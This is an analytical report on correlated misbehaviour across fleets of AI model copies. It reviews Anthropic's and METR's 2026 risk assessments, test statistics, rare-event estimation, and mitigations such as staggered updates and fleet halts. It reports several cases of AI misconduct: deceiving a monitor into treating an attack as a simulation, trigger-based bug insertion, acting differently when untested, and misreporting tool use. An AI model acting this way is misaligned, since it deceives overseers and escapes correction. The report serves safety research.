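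It is hard to keep a reviewer's context separate from the worker's. The reviewer needs to see enough of the work to judge it, but anything both copies read could contain the trigger for misbehavior. The worker's explanations can also mislead the reviewer, as when Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded one of Anthropic's monitors that a real attack was a simulation. A company could show the reviewer just the worker's actions, but the reviewer might then miss misbehavior that only the reasoning reveals.

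Developers can also use a different model as the reviewer. In April, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to monitor much of Mythos Preview's work and to check proposed changes to its code. The study of jailbreaks in small models suggests that separately trained models share fewer failures than close copies do. But Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are still related, because Anthropic began shaping Mythos Preview's behavior by training it on reasoning written by earlier Claude models. It is unknown how much this leads the two to overlook the same misbehavior.

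### Three kinds of risk in the August report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents a more formal version of the case. Its section on misalignment covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally. Risk here means the catastrophic harm expected from misaligned behavior after accounting for safeguards.

Anthropic divides this risk into three parts. *Known misalignment* is misalignment that the company has reason to believe exists, such as a tendency to break rules to complete a task. The other two parts are unknown pervasive misalignment and unknown context-dependent misalignment, in both cases severe enough to contribute to a catastrophe. The risk from each part is:

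probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

| Kind of misalignment | How likely is it to exist? | How much harm would it do? | Would safeguards prevent catastrophic harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Anthropic has already seen it | Low expected harm | Likely |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely | No rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Rated together with harm | Low expected harm | Likely |

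As Zvi notes, the formula is true by definition, so its usefulness depends on whether anyone can estimate its parts. Correlation affects each part differently.

### Correlation in the probability

Like the hidden bit discussed earlier, pervasive misalignment is present in every copy or in none, so running more copies through the same tests adds little evidence about it. Anthropic relies instead on its experience with earlier models, its attempts to create misaligned models on purpose, the details of how it trained the current ones, and its pre-release assessment.

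The argument from earlier models depends on similarity rather than independence. Anthropic trained Mythos 5 in much the same way as its predecessors, which showed no sign of severe pervasive misalignment, so Mythos 5 probably doesn't have it either. But that similarity could mean that every generation shares a fault that the company's tests can't detect.

The lines of evidence also share the assumption that current models are bad at hiding misalignment. Anthropic acknowledges that if this is wrong, many of its other claims fail too. As an illustration, suppose each of four checks would miss a pervasively misaligned model 10% of the time. If the checks were independent, all four would miss it once in 10,000 times. If there were also a 5% chance that the model could hide well enough to defeat every check, all four would miss it just over 5% of the time, or about 500 times as often.

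Testing can miss context-dependent misalignment if it never includes the trigger. In its April report, Anthropic described a model it had trained to put bugs in code only after working through several sessions with the same memory file. The company's usual audit missed the problem, although it had caught the deliberately misaligned models in all the earlier exercises. The company's monitoring did detect the bugs. If a thousand copies shared such a file, they might all start adding bugs at about the same time.

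Anthropic acknowledges in the limitations of its August assessment that some forms of context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

### Correlation in the harm

To estimate total expected harm, an analyst could in principle add up the expected harm from every misaligned action. The sum would be correct even if the actions were correlated, but only if each estimate accounted for what other copies were doing. In the earlier example of a company with 5,000 security checks, one weakened check does almost no harm by itself but could be disastrous if the other four on the same route are weak too. An analyst who rated each weakened check separately would rate all 500 as minor problems, even if five of them were on the same route.

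Whether copies misbehave independently matters most for known misalignment, where the individual actions are common and seem mild. Zvi accepts that its expected harm is low if only catastrophes count, but worries that Anthropic is too confident that the behavior is unsystematic.

Risk estimates also depend on which failures they include. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) counted "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations" as part of the threat. The April and August reports exclude honest mistakes, even though the experiments on coding and exam questions found strong correlations in such mistakes. If thousands of agents made the same honest mistake in a critical system, the damage could be severe, but the August estimate would not include it.

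### Correlation in the safeguards

The last part of the formula uses the repeated-attempts argument again. For most reversible threats from Anthropic's internal use of its models, the August case argues that a model that attempted harm would probably do so many times, and that many of those attempts would happen where monitoring could detect them. Monitoring would then probably catch at least one, and staff would fix the problem.

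A shared trigger strengthens the first step, but a shared blind spot could make the third fail, and a burst of attacks within an hour could leave no time for the fourth. Anthropic makes a separate argument about irreversible threats, such as a model copying itself to outside computers, where a later fix might be useless.

The parts of the formula can also be correlated with one another. An estimate of how well safeguards would work against pervasive misalignment has to assume that a model already has it and that every test has missed it. Zvi rejects Anthropic's claim that safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent the harm, because a model that had escaped detection for that long would probably escape the safeguards too. If, for example, safeguards prevent 80% of the harm from an ordinary misaligned model but only 20% from one that has passed every test, using the 80% figure would understate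 the risk by a factor of four.

### A trigger that is present everywhere except in tests

Zvi's broadest objection is to the division between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment. The context that triggers misbehavior could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. That trigger would be absent from tests but present in much of the model's real work, as with the reward-seeking discussed earlier.

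This case could survive testing, like context-dependent misalignment, and affect most copies at once, like pervasive misalignment. Zvi thinks context-dependent misalignment may be more dangerous than pervasive misalignment.

Despite these objections, Zvi agrees with Anthropic that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely in current models and that the overall risk should be rated "low". Anthropic's individual claims implied a rating of "very low", but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain. It cited the recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

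### METR's review

In METR's outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low in July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or its success in aligning the models. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

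Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but the reviewers say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing their work.

If METR is right about the models' capabilities, several of Anthropic's claims depend on those capabilities being limited. A less capable model is worse at hiding its aims, choosing when to act and carrying out a long attack, so a more capable successor could weaken all of these defenses at once. For example, if an attack requires five steps and a model has a 20% chance of completing each, it would succeed about once in 3,000 attempts. If the next model had a 40% chance at each step, it would succeed about once in 100.

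## How can tests and risk estimates allow for correlation?

Suppose a developer tests a model in 20 scenarios, runs each one 50 times, and sees no misbehavior in any of the 1,000 runs. The highest misbehavior rate consistent with this result depends on how strongly runs of the same scenario are correlated.

If the runs were independent, a model with misbehavior rate p would pass all 1,000 with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, which is the usual 95% upper bound on the misbehavior rate. A model that misbehaved more often than that would probably have failed at least one run.

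But copies that run the same scenario tend to act alike. With an intraclass correlation (ρ) of 0.3 within scenarios, the effective number of instances falls from 1,000 to about 64, which raises the bound to about 4.6%. If repeating a scenario adds no information, the developer has only 20 observations and the bound is about 14%.

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total runs | Effective number (ρ = 0.3) | 95% upper bound after a clean test |
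|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 64 | 4.6% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 67 | 4.4% |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 270 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.3% |

Running the same 20 scenarios 20 times as often hardly changes the bound. Spreading the original 1,000 runs over 100 scenarios cuts it by three-quarters without more computing, but requires writing 80 more scenarios.

A test with no failures can't be used to estimate ρ, so the developer has to take a value from similar tests that did find failures, such as the figure of about 0.3 for voice agents completing tasks. The effective number is also an approximation. It works well if a trigger is present in some scenarios and causes about a third of the copies that encounter it to fail, since 50 runs would almost certainly reveal such a trigger wherever it appeared. If the failure rates followed a beta distribution with the same ρ, the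 bound would be about 1.9%. The 4.6% figure is therefore rough, but 0.3% is much too low under either calculation. All of these bounds also assume that the developer picked the scenarios at random from real use.

### Error bars for grouped tests

When a test does find failures, the developer can estimate the error from the results. A *standard error* measures how far a test's average is likely to be from the true average. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends *clustered standard errors*, a method from the social sciences for observations that come in groups. Let n be the total number of scores, s̄ their average, and sᵢ and sⱼ the scores of two different runs in one group. Then:

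(clustered error)² = (ordinary error)² + (1/n²) × the sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) over all ordered pairs in the same group

If runs of the same scenario tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products of their deviations from it are mostly positive, and the error bar widens. If runs of the same scenario always give the same result, each scenario counts as one observation, however many times it is run.

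Clustered standard errors can be much larger than ordinary ones. One reading test has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Miller found that the clustered standard error on this test was three times the ordinary one. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of independent observations, so the test was only about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions.

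The calculation is easy to run. The Python library *evalci* (2026) was written for comparing models on this kind of test data, including repeated answers to the same item. But clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are only a few groups, such as 20. When a test finds no misbehavior, the formula gives a standard error of zero, so the upper bound is more useful.

Miller also shows why new scenarios are worth more than repeats. In this report's notation, if a developer runs each of m independently chosen scenarios K times, then:

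variance of the test's average = (Var(θ) + E[θ(1 − θ)]/K) / m

Var(θ) is the variation between scenarios, and E[θ(1 − θ)] is the average variation due to chance within a scenario. Extra repeats reduce only the chance part, while extra scenarios reduce both. In Miller's example, the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, which makes ρ one-third. Doubling the number of questions halves the variance. Halving it with repeats alone takes four runs of every question, and repeats can never cut it by more than two-thirds.

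Miller advises against removing the chance part by turning down the randomness of the model's sampling, because this can turn chance variation into variation between questions. With the randomness set to zero, a model would always answer correctly a question it previously got right 60% of the time, and would always get wrong one it previously got right 40% of the time. In Miller's true-or-false example, this triples the variance that remains after unlimited repeats.

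Repeating a test in the same context is still useful for finding low rates of misbehavior. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With normal sampling and 10,000 attempts at each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. A developer who plans to give 10,000 copies the same context needs to know about harmful answers that are this rare.

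Testers can create a new scenario by rewording an existing one. Angell and colleagues had another AI reword requests, without trying to trick the models, and the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated rate rose from about one in a million to 19% with the rewording, out of 25, that was most likely to produce a harmful answer. Testing 50 wordings once each will therefore usually reveal more than testing one wording 50 times. The wordings are still about the same subject, so an analyst should put them in one group when calculating the error.

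### From test rates to expected incidents

The average number of incidents is the unconditional rate multiplied by the number of sessions. This rate is hard to work out because the developer has to know how often each context occurs.

One solution is to take the contexts from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this with ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI cut each conversation off after a user message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. The forecast was the share of these replies that contained misbehavior. Across 20 kinds of misbehavior and three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates OpenAI later measured.

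The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate in only 11 of the 20 categories than assuming that rates had not changed, though it did better when rates had changed a lot.

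Real conversations also make it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labeled at least 98.9% of traditional test transcripts as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. This makes the method better suited to finding misbehavior that appears only when a model thinks it isn't being tested.

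A forecast of the average misbehavior rate can still miss changes over time. For the typical category, the rate varied more during one model's release than between one model and the next. Some of that variation came from changes to the system prompt and other adjustments. A developer who assumed a single rate for the whole release would see the daily count of incidents vary more than expected.

### Working through the triggers

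The chance of a large event also depends on how many copies share a context at one time. Sampling conversations one by one doesn't show this, so the developer has to estimate it separately for each trigger:

1. List what many copies share, such as prompt templates, files, tools, outside services and the model version.
2. Use records of past faults to estimate how often each of these goes wrong.
3. Use activity logs to count how many copies a fault would reach at once.
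4. Reproduce the fault in a test and measure how often copies misbehave when they meet it.
5. Multiply the number of copies by that rate to get the size of one event, then multiply by the frequency to get the yearly average.

Repeated runs suit the fourth step, because the developer already has the trigger and wants to know how often the model misbehaves when it is present. If 10 of 50 runs misbehave, the true rate is probably between 10% and 34%.

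The table applies the procedure to an imaginary fleet.

| Trigger | Times a year | Copies reached each time | Misbehavior rate | Incidents each time | Average incidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible task given to one copy | 50,000 | 1 | 20% | 0.2 | 10,000 |
| Faulty template at one customer | 100 | 500 | 5% | 25 | 2,500 |
| Outage of a widely used tool | 4 | 20,000 | 1% | 200 | 800 |
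| Faulty update to the model | 0.1 | 500,000 | 2% | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The average is 14,300 incidents a year, or 39 a day. Impossible tasks cause 70% of them, so a developer trying to lower the average would start there. But impossible tasks come one at a time. Only a faulty update could cause 1,000 incidents at once, and there is about a 10% chance of one in any year. Reporting only the average would make updates look like a minor problem, because they contribute just 7% of it.

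The developer should therefore report the average and the large events separately, for instance as "39 incidents a day, with a 10% chance each year of an event with about 10,000".

The rates in the table are uncertain. The 2% for a faulty update could mean that every faulty update makes 2% of copies misbehave, or that one in 25 makes half of them misbehave and the other updates have no effect. The yearly average is the same, but in the second case the developer should prepare for an event with 250,000 incidents about once in 250 years. An analyst can allow for this by simulating many possible years and, for each event, drawing one rate for all the copies it reaches, as nuclear analysts do for pumps of the same type. If copies can influence one another, the simulation also has to include the copies that misbehave because of what the first ones wrote.

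The hardest part is making the list, because the estimate leaves out any trigger that nobody has thought of, however dangerous it is. For example, OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, so a list based on its tests would have left sycophancy out.

### An allowance for shared failures

Nuclear engineers also have to allow for causes they can't fully list. Suppose a power plant has two backup pumps, and each fails once in every 1,000 times operators need it. If the pumps failed independently, both would fail once in a million times.

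The *beta-factor model* assumes that some fraction of each pump's failures, β (beta), comes from a cause that disables both pumps. With Q as the chance that one pump fails:

P(both fail) = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

If β is 10%, this is about one in 10,000, or 100 times the figure for independent pumps. Almost all of it comes from βQ. A third pump would lower the independent figure to one in a billion, but the beta-factor figure would stay at about one in 10,000 because the shared cause disables that pump too. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page from a software manual, calls the beta-factor model the most basic model of common-cause failure.

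For two parts that rarely fail, β is almost the same as ρ. But the model is too crude for a large fleet, because few triggers make every copy misbehave. The faulty update in the table makes only 2% of the copies it reaches misbehave. Engineers have more detailed models for partial failures. O'Connor and Mosleh describe one of the most widely used in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*. It takes its ratios of shared to independent failures from records, and its standard form has a separate fraction for events that disable exactly one part, exactly two, and so on.

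AI developers lack those records. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, relies on staff at Idaho National Laboratory to search plants' failure reports for events with a common cause, classify them and enter them in a database. Analysts use this database to estimate the parameters. No comparable public database exists for misbehavior by AI copies.

Borrowing the nuclear values would be a mistake. They describe small groups of pumps, valves and generators, whereas hundreds of thousands of AI copies may share a trigger. Unlike pumps, AI copies can also read each other's messages. A pump design may stay in service for decades, but developers replace their models within months, so much of the evidence about a model would soon be out of date. A β of 10% for AI agents would be a guess, but a better one than the β of zero that an analyst implicitly assumes by multiplying failure rates.

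The way engineers group parts is easier to apply to AI copies. They look for parts with a similar purpose, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. The equivalents for AI would include the model version, the prompt template, the tools and the customer. A copy can belong to several groups, so it can be affected by a faulty template that reaches one customer's copies or by a faulty update that reaches every customer's.

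Analysts can also overcorrect for correlation. The NRC warns that uncertainty in this kind of modeling can lead them to overestimate shared failures and so distort decisions. An AI developer who treated the whole fleet as a single group for every trigger would make the same mistake, and might spend money on rare mass failures when it would do more good spent on the impossible tasks.

### Inputs too rare to appear in a test

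Some triggers are too rare for any practical test to include. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a much smaller test how bad the worst inputs would be. For each query, they measured what they call the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a model's answer shows the unwanted behavior. This is θ(x) for a single query x.

A query that produces misbehavior once in a million tries will almost certainly produce none in 50 runs. But if another query in the same test has a rate of one in 10,000, the difference between the two rates suggests how quickly the highest rate rises as the number of queries grows. Jones and colleagues found that −log θ, where θ is the highest misbehavior rate among the queries, tends to fall by a constant factor each time the number of queries is multiplied by ten. They estimated this trend from the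 ten highest rates in the test and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a rate of one in a million and the worst of 1,000 has a rate of one in 10,000. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, which is two-thirds of its earlier value. If the trend continues, the exponent will be about 2.7 for the worst of 10,000 queries (a rate of about one in 460) and about 1.8 for the worst of 100,000 (about one in 60).

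When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about requests for dangerous information were within a factor of ten. Most of these forecasts were about the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer. They also gave models many system prompts and forecast how often the models would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions. The method was fairly accurate there too, but choosing an answer to a question is very different from misbehaving during hours of work.

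To forecast whether a model will misbehave at all, Jones and colleagues multiply together the chances that each query passes without incident, which treats the queries as independent draws from one fixed distribution. But if 100,000 sessions each use one of 1,000 templates, only 1,000 templates are drawn. In the example above, the worst template would have a misbehavior rate of about one in 10,000 rather than one in 60, but it would reach about 100 copies instead of one. The developer would need to forecast the worst template's rate and multiply it by the number of copies that use that template.

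Later work has mostly reduced the number of samples needed to measure individual failure rates. Angell and colleagues make a model less safe by altering its internal activity, so that harmful answers become common. They then count those answers, giving less weight to those the original model was less likely to write. This technique, *importance sampling*, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than running the original model. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, instead blend a safe and an unsafe version of a small model in different proportions. They measure the failure rate in the blends where it is high, then extend the trend to estimate the safe version's rate.

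*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) went furthest, estimating the probability of events as rare as one in a billion. The models were small, and most of the events were simple enough to check by other means. For events rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of the estimates for a typical event on the smaller model were off by a factor of about 16 or less. That is good for such rare events but too uncertain for a detailed safety plan.

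Pernice and Aranguri point out that the trend Jones and colleagues found may be due more to differences between prompts than to randomness in the model's answers. Those differences matter most for copies that share a context, because they make up the variance of θ.

Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst rate among held-back queries, again assuming that the queries were independent. The forecasts were accurate, but the held-back queries were a random 70% of the rewordings. Most of them probably closely resembled queries in the other 30%, so this was an easier test than forecasting the worst rate among requests on new subjects.

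The choice of inputs matters just as much for methods that don't need access to a model's weights. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used as few as 200 queries to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They generated the prompts from another model's vocabulary, and switching to a different model for this step changed the estimates substantially. They warn that the results are for comparing models and don't measure how often the behavior occurs in real use.

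None of these methods can extrapolate to a trigger unlike anything in the test. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests that resemble use in 2026 would find a misbehavior rate of zero, but on the first day of 2032 every copy that could see the date would start misbehaving. Hilton thinks examining the inside of a model is more promising for such cases than sampling its outputs, but has so far tested the idea only on very small models.

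### Mixing models

A developer who can't rule out a large event can still make it smaller. One way is to run different models, so that a fault in one doesn't reach the whole fleet. If half of the copies in the imaginary fleet ran on a second model, a faulty update would cause 5,000 incidents instead of 10,000. But either model could receive a faulty update, so such events would happen twice as often and the average number of incidents would stay the same. A faulty template or a malicious web page could still affect both models.

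The best evidence on choosing models is still Tieman and Markou's exam-question study, in which varied teams of five models gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote. Requiring four of the five to agree mainly made those teams leave more questions unanswered. The improvement was modest partly because the 38 models, from 20 providers, were not very different from one another. Retraining one model with only the order of its post-training examples changed would probably help even less, judging by the jailbreak study of identically trained models.

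A second model also costs money to license, test and write prompts for, and it may be worse at the job. In the coding study described earlier, the best mixed pair was slightly less accurate than its stronger member alone. A company can limit these drawbacks by using the second model only to review the first one's work. The reviewer needs few permissions, so a fault in it would also do less damage.

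### Staggering updates

A developer can release an update to a small share of copies first and wait before continuing. If the faulty update in the table went to 1% of the fleet, it would reach 5,000 copies and cause about 100 incidents. If someone noticed and stopped the release there, the event would be 100 times smaller than with a full release.

The early group has to be large enough to reveal the fault. Suppose copies normally misbehave once in 1,000 sessions and an update doubles that rate. In 5,000 sessions, the developer would expect 10 incidents instead of five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 100,000 sessions, the developer would expect 200 instead of 100, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

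A staggered release also lets the developer compare old and new versions at the same time. An outage or a busy Monday affects both, so it is less likely to hide a fault in the update or be mistaken for one. This comparison is especially helpful if misbehavior rates drift within a release as much as Williams and colleagues found.

A slower release would probably have protected many users from the sycophantic GPT-4o update, because staff noticed the problem within days. But waiting helps only if the developer measures the right thing, and users in OpenAI's earlier trial had liked the new version.

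The main drawback of releasing updates gradually is that it delays repairs as well as new features. If an update fixes a dangerous fault, releasing it to 1% of copies leaves the fault in the other 99%. Developers therefore need a faster way to release urgent fixes, but a mistake in one of those fixes would reach every copy at once.

### Isolating copies

Giving copies separate files, memories and software libraries makes it harder for misbehavior to spread between them and can limit how many copies a single faulty file reaches. If a customer's 500 copies worked in five separate groups of 100, an error in one group's files would cause about five incidents rather than 25, at the 5% rate in the table.

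The Hugging Face attack is the strongest evidence that isolation matters, although nobody knows how many of the agents would have attacked alone. It also shows how hard isolation is to achieve, because the agents found each other through a library meant only to supply software.

Isolated agents also lose the benefits of working together, and those benefits may explain part of the forum group's success in Anthropic's search for security flaws. A company could keep some of them by letting agents read a shared notebook that only a reviewer can add to, but communication would be slower and the reviewer might make mistakes.

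Giving each copy separate files doesn't prevent correlated misbehavior if the copies have the same disposition or receive the same update, but it does make test results easier to interpret. If a developer resets everything between runs, including any accounts the agents have created online, a later run can't pick up instructions that an earlier one left.

### Halting the whole fleet

A halt can end a joint failure sooner, but it doesn't make one less likely. Halting quickly matters most when misbehavior is spreading, because the number of affected copies can grow exponentially.

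Central control worked for OpenAI with GPT-4o and for Waymo during the San Francisco power cut, though only after the harm had begun. Neither company's systems resisted. A halt would be less certain to reach copies that had moved to outside computers or given themselves new accounts.

Halting every copy is also a shared failure, since all customers lose the service at once. Stopping agents that run a hospital's schedule or a bank's fraud checks could do more harm than leaving them on. Halting only the copies that share the suspected trigger would cause less disruption, but the developer first has to identify them.

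Correlation makes it harder to decide when to halt a fleet. Suppose a fleet averages 10 incidents a day and the developer sets an automatic halt at 30. If the copies were independent, the count would practically never reach 30 by chance. With the varying daily rate from the earlier example, where ρ is 0.01, it would reach 30 on about one day in 11, or 33 times a year. Raising the limit would prevent most of these halts, but a real emergency could then do more damage before triggering one.

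If the faulty file or instruction is still in place when all the copies restart together, every copy will encounter it again, this time at the same moment. A developer can avoid this by restarting a few copies first and checking what they do before restarting the rest.
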